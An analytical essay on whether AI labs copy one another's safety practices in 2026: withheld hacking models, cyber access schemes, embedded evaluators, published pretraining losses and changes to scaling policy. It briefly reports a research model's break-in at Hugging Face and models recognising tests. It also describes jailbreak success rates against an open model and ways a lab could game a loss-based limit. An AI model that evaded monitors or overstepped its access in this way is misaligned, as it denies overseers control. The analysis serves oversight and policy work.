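The gap may be larger than six months. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argues in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that open-weight models can look strong but cope less well with unfamiliar tasks. Clark has a stake in the question, but the British institute's tests also found a larger gap outside narrow hacking tasks. The biggest open models are also expensive to run and modify. Several people told the Asia Society that American chip controls can undermine safety by leaving labs with fewer resources for testing. More money and chips would solve that problem whether or not a lab is at the frontier.

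Outsiders need a lab's permission to study its newest models, as METR's researchers did when they tested GPT-4 before proposing safety frameworks. A lab can also let vetted researchers examine its weights, so they don't have to build a competing model. But the lab chooses whom to admit and how much to show them, and it can later withdraw access. This is a reason to have at least one careful developer with a very capable model, since that developer can always study its own system and can let others study it too. It could do so from second or third place, although it might then encounter a new danger some months after the leader did. A legal right of access would further weaken the argument for having such a developer, but SB 53 as passed requires no outside audits.

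## Withholding a stronger model: Claude Mythos in 2026

Holding back a dangerous model protects the public only while nobody else offers the same ability. Being ahead of other labs should therefore matter more for withholding a model than for publishing a test or training method. The main recent example is Mythos, Anthropic's class of models with advanced hacking abilities.

### From February to June

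Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February 2026. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model generally. Instead, it set up Project Glasswing, which let companies that maintain important software use the model to find flaws in their own code before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. In June it began adding about 150 more organisations, many in fields such as power, water and healthcare.

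The danger was probably real. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding a flaw from writing code that exploits it. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly measure exploitation, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the previous trend (90% interval of 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Mythos Preview's advantage at finding flaws was less clear. Twenty-one large organisations recorded many more serious flaws that spring than in 2025, but Glasswing had also paid for much more searching. The model found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked open-source program.

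Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 2 June, that a general release would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. One week later it released Fable 5 to the public, with risky requests about hacking or biology routed to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had said the hard part was making safeguards both strong and precise, and the first version gave up some precision. An Anthropic manager told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" and that some legitimate work would also go to the weaker model (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Anthropic limited Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, to vetted organisations, and did the same with its successor, Mythos 5.2, in November.

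According to Constantin, Amodei wrote in his October post that the delay "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". A rough check with Epoch's general capabilities index supports him. Fable 5 scores 6.3 points higher than the best public model of February, or a little over five months of progress at the recent pace. By the same measure, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro is only about three weeks behind Fable 5. But Anthropic's February models may have been weaker than Fable 5, so five months probably overestimates the original lead.

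### What OpenAI and Google did

OpenAI began restricting access two months before Anthropic announced Glasswing. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (5 February 2026) describes a scheme that accompanied GPT-5.3-Codex. Anyone could use the model, but OpenAI trained it to refuse clearly malicious requests and monitored it for suspicious activity. Security researchers could apply to an invitation-only programme for more permissive models.

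The scheme followed from OpenAI's own tests and policy. OpenAI wrote in GPT-5.3-Codex's system card that it had rated the model "high" for hacking, and applied the matching safeguards, as a precaution.

On 14 April, a week after the Glasswing announcement, OpenAI opened the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also offered the most thoroughly vetted users GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security requests. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) called this "OpenAI's answer to Claude Mythos", though he noted that the scheme dated from February. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) traces the approach to the company's own work since 2023 and doesn't mention Anthropic. Glasswing may have affected when OpenAI made its announcement, but OpenAI had probably started training GPT-5.4-Cyber before Glasswing was announced.

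OpenAI also disagreed with Anthropic's approach, without naming the company. It wrote that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and proposed admitting as many legitimate users as it could verify.

| Date in 2026 | Developer | For the public | For vetted users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex, with safeguards | More permissive models, by invitation |
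| 7 April | Anthropic | No Mythos-class model | Mythos Preview |
| 14 April | OpenAI | GPT-5.4, with safeguards | GPT-5.4-Cyber |
| Late April to 7 May | OpenAI | GPT-5.5, with safeguards | GPT-5.5-Cyber |
| 9 June | Anthropic | Fable 5, with safeguards | Mythos 5 |
| 14 August | Z.ai | Model weights promised in two weeks | Early access for security partners |

OpenAI put its best model, GPT-5.5, on general sale in late April, little more than two weeks after Anthropic had held back its own. This is the clearest sign that OpenAI did not follow Anthropic. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the model about as good at cyberattacks as Mythos Preview. The security expert Schneier (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that anyone could use it. Epoch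 AI later explained that some comparisons had used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, or tests too easy to separate the two models. On harder tests of exploitation, Mythos Preview was well ahead.

By June, Anthropic was offering a model with safeguards to everyone and a more permissive one to vetted users, much like the arrangement OpenAI had introduced in February. Anthropic may have arrived at this independently, since it is a fairly obvious way to sell a model that helps both attackers and defenders.

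Google's case is less informative because it joined Glasswing as a partner, and so was using a competitor's restricted model, and because it probably had less to withhold. On a benchmark of complete attacks that Epoch cites, Mythos Preview completed 29% of the tasks, while Google's older Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark completed none.

### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI withheld a model long before Mythos. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce fake news and spam, so it first published a version less than a tenth of the size. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Many researchers accused it of exaggerating the danger for publicity.

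OpenAI hoped other developers would also release their models in stages. In August 2019 it reported that Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had adopted similar approaches. It had also spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Within days, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own version of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Salesforce released a model of similar size in September.

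OpenAI was a leader in text generation at the time, and its example persuaded some researchers. That wasn't enough, because one group with modest resources could end the delay for everybody. Keeping the weights private became much more common after 2020, when OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 over the internet and companies had a commercial reason to withhold them.

### How long the head start lasted

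In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 ten weeks later, on 14 August. It delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to do safety work, and anyone could download them by early September.

On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic has an interest in portraying a competitor's free model as dangerous. But the competitor, Z.ai, had also advertised the model's hacking skill, and CAISI, the American government's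 testing centre, rated it the most capable open-weight model in this area.

GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up with the model Anthropic announced in April, but not with the newer Mythos 5. In Z.ai's own results, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, while Mythos 5 scored 78.0% (Baptista and Chen, Reuters).

Defenders therefore had nearly five months between the start of Glasswing and the release of GLM-5.3's weights, about what one would expect from the general gap between open and closed models. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put that gap at 4 to 7 months for hacking, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

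Anthropic could decide when to begin the head start but could not control how long it lasted. If it had kept Fable 5 from the public until the end of the year, attackers would still have had GLM-5.3 by September. The value of the head start also depended on how fast software companies could fix the flaws they found. Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones by June, but Anthropic said that checking, reporting and repairing them had become the bottleneck.

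It is hard to tell how much harm the delay prevented. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who observed that, by 6 October, nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3. This is weak evidence that the model was harmless, because attackers who run an open model on their own machines are hard to observe. Saxe made the same point about the previous version in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*.

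### Safety and commercial motives

Withholding a model can also be good business. Telling the world's largest companies that a product is too dangerous for general sale is effective advertising, and Glasswing gave many of them a trial. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens (the pieces of text a model reads) and $125 per million output tokens. Fable 5 launched at $10 and $50, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, and Axios described that as double the price of Anthropic's Opus models. Mythos Preview therefore cost about five times as much as Opus. If the price reflected the cost of running the model, Anthropic might have struggled to offer it to everyone in April even if it had wanted to.

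These motives don't explain everything Anthropic did. Epoch's evidence suggests that the company did not invent the danger, and for about seven weeks OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to the public while Anthropic withheld its strongest model. Anthropic admitted in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that many users thought Fable 5's safeguards were too broad, which would be odd if the safeguards were only marketing. Mowshowitz accepts that the nine decisions Amodei listed in October, including the Mythos delay, were costly, though he thinks other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. Safety was probably a real motive, and the commercial benefits made it easier to act on.

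The mixture of motives affects what competitors are likely to copy. Anthropic and OpenAI both eventually offered stronger hacking tools to customers they had vetted, which reduces misuse and also brings in business. OpenAI did not copy the expensive part of Anthropic's decision, which was withholding its best general model from everyone else.

### Withholding a model and persuading others to withhold theirs

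Z.ai provides the best evidence that Anthropic's example influenced a competitor. Baptista and Chen noticed that Z.ai's plan to start with selected partners and widen access through a "consistent and responsible process" echoed the language of Glasswing. Z.ai also said it would reserve its most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. But it presented the launch as a challenge to closed models like Mythos, arguing that small security teams and open-source developers needed these tools too. Axios reported that Z.ai also acknowledged it could not control how people used or modified the model once the weights were public.

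Z.ai published the weights despite warnings from the leading labs. Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

Competitors may even have been more eager to copy Mythos's dangerous ability to find software flaws than Anthropic's restraint in releasing it. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find such flaws and published its scores beside those of Mythos 5. In June the Chinese security company 360 had claimed that its system matched Mythos. Both companies might have done this work anyway, but by announcing Mythos, Anthropic had shown them what was possible and given them a target.

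The US government had more power to make a developer withhold a model. In June, a government order forced Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 three days after its release. The government lifted the restrictions after Anthropic added safeguards, according to SC Magazine UK. A leading lab may influence how governments use this power. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that the Mythos announcement appeared to make the Trump administration rethink its position on AI regulation. But an American order can't stop a Chinese company from publishing a model in China.

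Mythos is still a good argument for having a careful lab near the front. If Anthropic had been six months slower, it would have had its first Mythos-class model in August, the month Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, and withholding it would have achieved very little. A lab can delay the spread of a dangerous ability without changing any competitor's behaviour, so this benefit doesn't depend on a race to the top.

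Giving defenders a head start also doesn't require a lab to be ahead of every competitor. The head start ended when Z.ai released a comparable model without effective safeguards, so its length depended on Anthropic's lead over Z.ai. If OpenAI had built such a model first and restricted it in the same way, defenders could have had a similar head start with Anthropic in second place.

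## Embedded evaluators and published training losses in late 2026

Anthropic lost part of its lead by withholding Mythos. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also each gave up some secrecy. In September, Anthropic promised to let outside assessors work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees. In November, OpenAI published training losses, a measure of its models' progress that AI companies normally keep private. Neither company waited for the other to promise the same, so the two moves help test whether other labs follow one frontier lab's example.

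### The employees' statement of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of rival frontier AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that models' abilities could then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask any company to slow down yet.

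Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, names Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signatories. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also signed, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. Mowshowitz quotes a count from that evening that put the signatories at 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. xAI was the only company he found conspicuously missing.

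Anthropic's employees were by far the most likely to sign, as expected at a company that attracts people who care about safety. But more than half of the signatures came from elsewhere, and Anthropic's rank can hardly explain those from its rivals' employees. The Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI had disclosed about a week earlier, is a more obvious reason. Nolan reports that it caused widespread alarm both inside and outside the labs.

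The statement makes the events of the autumn harder to interpret. Amodei, Pachocki and Kaplan had all endorsed the same goal before they wrote the three main announcements discussed below. Some of what looks like one lab copying another may be three people acting on a view they already shared in July.

The signatories also wrote that every company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". Slowing down is probably the safety practice that would hurt a company most, and Amodei had now signed a statement that competition discourages any company from doing it alone. That position is consistent with his calls for legislation, but it limits what he can expect a race to the top to achieve.

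### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in the first half of September 2026. According to his November summary, the essay proposed that AI companies give embedded evaluators employee-like access, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI together, and that the United States seek agreement with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step at once, whatever its rivals did.

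*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the pledge. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and called their work the key step in verifying any promise to slow down.

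On 29 September, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, explained why evaluators need so much access. According to its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outsiders until recently often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. That is too late to catch a model that does damage while its developer is still using it internally. Such tests could not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development and involved a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. A model's safety also depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use, and testers can't judge those by questioning the model.

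Anthropic said in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR had started work with employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR's team had six members, with company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic could require them to redact some sensitive findings.

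METR had tried a version of this arrangement at four companies before Amodei made his pledge. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. Safety frameworks developed in a similar way, with METR working out the practice and Anthropic being the first to make it a standing public commitment. All four companies joined the pilot although some had much stronger models than others, which suggests that an outside organisation can do much to spread a safety practice by asking companies to take part.

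Competition soon limited what evaluators could tell the public under the new arrangement. In early November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

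The earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was done on worse terms. The reviewers worked only from a report that Anthropic had written in August, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic removed nothing, even though the reviewers judged its report far too weak to rule out dangerous behaviour by its models with confidence. Anthropic's embedded evaluators learned more, but much of what they learned stayed secret, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than before.

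Gyges argued in mid-September, before the team arrived, that METR did not deserve that trust. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar connections might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objected that METR had too few staff and that any authority it had at Anthropic would last only as long as the company wished.

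The last two objections are hard to answer. Six people can follow only a small part of the work at a company with more than 5,000 employees, and Anthropic could send them home, which a bank can't do to its supervisors. The critical October review is some evidence against the charge that METR is too friendly to be useful, but while METR can embarrass a company, it is still far from being able to stop one.

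### The White House accord and its deadlines

About two weeks after Amodei's essay, on 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu describes the accord as a deliberately light one-page document, which President Trump called "morally binding". It calls for four layers of controls and auditing, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists as controls on the models, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by the company's board. The accord mentions possible future laws or regulations only vaguely.

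Deadlines were added to the accord on 3 December. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House said the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

| | Anthropic's pledge | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | First half of September 2026 | 29 September 2026 |
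| Companies committed | Anthropic | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Outsiders' role | Embedded evaluators with ongoing, employee-like access | Independent auditors or evaluators |
| What they look at | Models, training, incidents and safety commitments | The company's controls, with standards still to come |
| Timing | METR's team at work by 15 October | Auditors hired by 31 December |
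| What backs it | The company's promise | The company's promise to the president |

Under both sets of terms, outsiders check a company's safety work. In October, Anthropic wrote that the signatories had pledged to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators", a phrase that leaves each company a good deal of choice. A company could plausibly satisfy the accord with an auditor who visits once a year to confirm that it follows its written procedures, whereas METR's team can use Anthropic's internal tools and examine how it trains its models.

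Amodei wrote in November that the accord "advocated similar steps across the industry", but he did not claim credit for it. His essay may have helped put outside evaluation on the agenda, but two weeks is a short time for a proposal to reach a presidential document, and there were other causes. Basu presents the accord as Washington's response to a run of AI safety failures. METR and other organisations had also been arguing for earlier and deeper access for some time.

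It is uncertain whether OpenAI, Google or Meta has since given an evaluator the standing access that METR has at Anthropic. On the day of the signing, Apollo wrote that it had taken steps toward becoming an embedded evaluator, so at least one organisation besides Anthropic's partners was preparing for such work. There is much better evidence that Anthropic's rivals promised outside audits than that they adopted Anthropic's version of them.

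The accord brought in companies that had not followed other companies' good examples. xAI is outside the Frontier Model Forum, and its employees were largely absent from the July statement. Meta had refused to sign the EU's code of practice. Both signed the accord in front of the president. An auditor's contract could prove as empty as some of the frameworks that followed the Seoul summit, and that will be hard to judge until the companies and the White House settle the minimum standards.

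### OpenAI's pretraining losses

Developers train a language model in two main stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for solving problems, writing code and being a helpful assistant. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, after the first stage alone. If the model gave probability *p*ᵢ to the piece of text that actually came next at position *i*, its loss over *N* pieces is

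*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*ᵢ

A model that gave every correct piece a probability of one in four would have a loss of log 4, or about 1.39. Researchers often convert the loss *L* to "perplexity", which is *e* raised to the power *L*. Lower figures are better for both measures. The perplexity in this example is 4, the same as for a guess among four equally likely options.

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures for models going back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Two days later, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed them for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. OpenAI had measured 13 models on a fixed set of material from its codebase. Their loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. With natural logarithms, these rates mean that perplexity fell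 by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

Published training losses can help competitors. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from a Chinese AI news site, explains that labs regard their loss curves as among their most sensitive secrets because the curves reflect the quality of a company's data, model designs and training methods. A competitor could compare the published losses with its own to learn whether it was ahead or whether better methods exist. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would give OpenAI's competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

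He proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until researchers' ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. A limit on loss is attractive because developers can measure loss before they know what a model can do. Loss is also likely to remain useful as a measure as models improve, whereas models have already reached the top scores on many older benchmarks.

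OpenAI's explanations for the disclosure point to more than one influence. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote of "shared" safety measures and linked the word to a September essay by Amodei, a competitor's chief executive. Publicly connecting his proposal to Amodei's is much better evidence of influence than a similarity between two policies. Altman instead connected the disclosure to the White House accord. In a post quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wrote that labs had agreed under the accord to establish standards and best practices, and that discussing perplexity could further those goals.

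Amodei's essay and the accord may both have mattered. In the essay, Amodei called for pacing but did not specify how to measure it, and the companies committed in the accord to standards that nobody had yet written. Pachocki had signed the employees' statement before either existed, so he may have needed little persuading.

### Why loss is only a rough guide to danger

Reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable without changing its pretraining loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had capability scores of 127 and 149 but about the same loss. A limit on loss would therefore have applied equally to both. The scores are probably on the scale of Epoch AI's index, in which case the difference amounts to about a year and a half of progress at the recent pace.

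OpenAI's longer record has the same problem. Mowshowitz points out that pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Yet GPT-5, released before GPT-5.2, already scored about 24 points above GPT-4 on Epoch's index. Loss would have been a poor warning of danger for most of the period when labs were writing their first safety frameworks, though it may be a better one now that pretraining is improving quickly again.

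Nobody knows in advance which abilities will appear at a given loss. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that no one on Earth had predicted where particular capabilities would fall on OpenAI's chart. A limit might therefore be loose enough to allow a dangerous model or strict enough to block a harmless one.

Comparing companies is even harder, because loss depends on the test material and on how a model divides text into pieces. Two labs can therefore get different figures for equally good models. OpenAI tested on its own code, which other labs don't have. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected the recent acceleration was partly an artefact of measurement, and that OpenAI admits its test set was small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the acceleration.

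Computing power, the measure legislators have used, also has problems. 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote in early December that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ operations each, and often far less. California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶ operations, so a model can apparently be among the best in the world without reaching the level legislators associated with severe risks. Training loss would at least reflect the better training methods that made this possible.

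### Anthropic's reply

OpenAI's disclosure was awkward for Anthropic, which had called for pacing but had just redacted much of METR's evidence about Anthropic's progress. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had. Nathan Calvin suspected that the unredacted METR assessment contained Anthropic's loss figures, though he had no inside information. Ajeya Cotra of METR hoped other companies would follow OpenAI's example.

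On 30 November, Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic had said it preferred tests of what models can do but had not named a specific alternative to perplexity. He called on the company to publish its figures.

Four days later, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's pretraining losses over time in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writing that he was "responding in kind". He called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution and said he was eager to collaborate on shared measures. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's data went back to Claude 1 in 2023 and included three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model.

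This is unusually good evidence that one lab's conduct changed another's. Kaplan named the article he was answering, and Anthropic matched it in only 12 days. If Calvin was right about the redactions, then in December Anthropic published a kind of information it had kept out of METR's assessment a month earlier. The data Anthropic disclosed could also help its competitors, so the change went further than a new policy document.

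OpenAI acted first in this case, and Anthropic followed. The two companies were almost level on Epoch AI's index in September, and both released new models that autumn. There is no sign that Anthropic responded because it thought OpenAI was in first place. Public pressure and Anthropic's own support for pacing better explain its response, since both made silence embarrassing.

Disclosures of this kind give some support to the frontier version of Amodei's claim. A lab that is two years behind has little to reveal by publishing its losses, so a leader that published its own in return would give away much more than it received. Two labs that are roughly level can make a fair exchange. This is a reason to keep up with the leader, though not to overtake it, and it applies more to secrets than to most safety practices. Mowshowitz had asked Google and other labs to publish their figures too, but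 on 6 December Lorica mentioned only OpenAI and Anthropic as having shared theirs.

The exchange also revealed that Anthropic's best internal model was well ahead of anything it sold, which the company had until then kept private. This knowledge helps governments and safety researchers prepare for what is coming, but it also gives competitors something to aim at, as Mythos did for Z.ai.

### Whether rivals could trust a shared limit

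Publishing past training losses doesn't restrain any lab. OpenAI and Anthropic would be committing to more than transparency only if they agreed to hold back a model, and each would then need to know that the other was doing so.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, show how easily a company could cheat. Suppose it trained an excellent model never to use the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to any text containing a Z, and because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its loss would be infinite, the worst possible score. Anyone would notice this trick, but a company could find subtler ones, or change its training method for good reasons that happened to make its loss look worse.

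To catch such tricks, auditors would need to be able to read a company's training code and data and run extra training to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki did not say who would judge compliance. They think a third party could fairly easily create a common test set for every lab, which would solve much of the problem of comparing labs.

Even honest companies would have reason to prepare for the end of a limit. They could keep discovering better training methods without using them on a large model. If the limit then collapsed, or one company abandoned it, models could improve very quickly. A thief or a departing employee could also take the unused methods to a competitor. According to Lorica, Anthropic made a related objection and added that a limit on pretraining would encourage labs to get more out of reinforcement learning, which brings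 its own difficulties in making models behave as intended.

Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit, because a delay is useful even if some of the lost progress returns later, and because companies could improve a flawed standard once they had one. They would prefer that it also restrict research on training methods. In November, Amodei listed embedded evaluators and limits on the pace of development among his five principles for a federal law, and the evaluators would make the limits easier to enforce. METR's team at Anthropic already has some of the access that an auditor of a shared limit would need. But Anthropic would have little reason to hold back a model based only on METR's findings about Anthropic. It would need someone with the same access at OpenAI and at any other company able to overtake them both.

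## When Anthropic loosened its policy, and what staying ahead costs

Anthropic had already made much of its caution depend on what its rivals do. In February 2026 it rewrote its responsible scaling policy and dropped the promise to pause that had set the first version apart. It argued that one company's restraint achieves little if the others carry on. If competitors copy a frontier lab's good practices, they may also follow when it weakens them.

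### The promise to pause and what replaced it

Anthropic used to describe the policy as a public promise not to train or release a model able to cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. GovAI read this as implying that the company would pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, omits this wording.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) presents the change as a response to a collective action problem. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It wrote that this had not happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

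The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, Anthropic recommends that once AI can automate AI research, every frontier developer should have security strong enough to resist well-resourced attackers, including states, and controls that even its own chief executive could not get around. At that point, Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research, keep detailed logs of its AI development, and develop better tests. It hopes to bring about the stronger measures through example, research and lobbying, but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

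| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | An implied promise to pause | No general promise to pause |
| Existing protections against chemical and biological misuse | Required | Still required, whatever rivals do |
| Protecting model weights from states | A future requirement for Anthropic | A recommendation for the industry |
| Public account of risks | System cards and occasional reports | Also a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals |
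| Outside review | Some expert input | Required for some heavily redacted risk reports |

A risk report has a broader scope than a system card. It covers all of Anthropic's public models and any internal ones that add significant risk, and it must explain why the company thinks the benefits justify the danger. If that explanation relies heavily on rivals posing similar risks anyway, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August presents its argument about misaligned models in eight numbered claims, then lists ways it could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than the company believes.

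The roadmap's goals are public but not binding. One was to build an internal system that found ways around the biological and chemical safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in Anthropic's bug bounty programme. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company achieved this in October 2026, almost three months early. A goal with no penalty for missing it can evidently lead to some safety work, though this one did not require the company to delay a product.

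Version 3.0 required Anthropic to commission an outside review only if a report covered a model past the automated-research threshold and left out so much that readers couldn't judge its conclusions. GovAI objected that the company would mostly be "grading its own homework". But METR reviewed parts of the August report before the policy required it.

### What Anthropic promised to do about competitors

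An appendix describes three situations in which Anthropic would respond to what its competitors were doing. The wording in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, is as follows in outline:

- **Anthropic is well ahead.** It has, or is about to have, a model past the automated-research threshold, and clear evidence that nobody else soon will. It will then delay development and release until it can strongly argue that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead.
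- **Every competitor with such a model is careful.** Anthropic will match their overall level of safety, and delay its own work if it has to.
- **One competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt something as good for no more effort or cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but it won't necessarily delay a model.

The first promise gives a reason to lead that is separate from setting an example, since a company far enough ahead can pause for a while without being overtaken. But leads in this industry are so short that the promise would rarely apply. OpenAI was almost level with Anthropic in autumn 2026, so Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence then that no competitor was close.

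The third promise puts a race to the top in writing, with Anthropic as the follower, and does not mention the competitor's rank. If Anthropic means it, a lab in fifth place could change Anthropic's conduct by inventing a cheap and effective safeguard. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that influence belongs mainly to the leader.

### Revisions before and after

Anthropic had been changing the policy since 2024. Version 2.0, released in October 2024, doubled the longest interval between full rounds of tests from three months to six and dropped the fixed sixfold safety buffer. Anthropic said that testing every three months had left staff too little time to test well. The new version also added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, so it was not simply a loosening. In March 2025 the company dropped its commitment to design tests for the next safety level before its models reached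 the current one. In May, the month it switched on its ASL-3 safeguards, it excluded more kinds of malicious insider from the threats that ASL-3 security had to stop.

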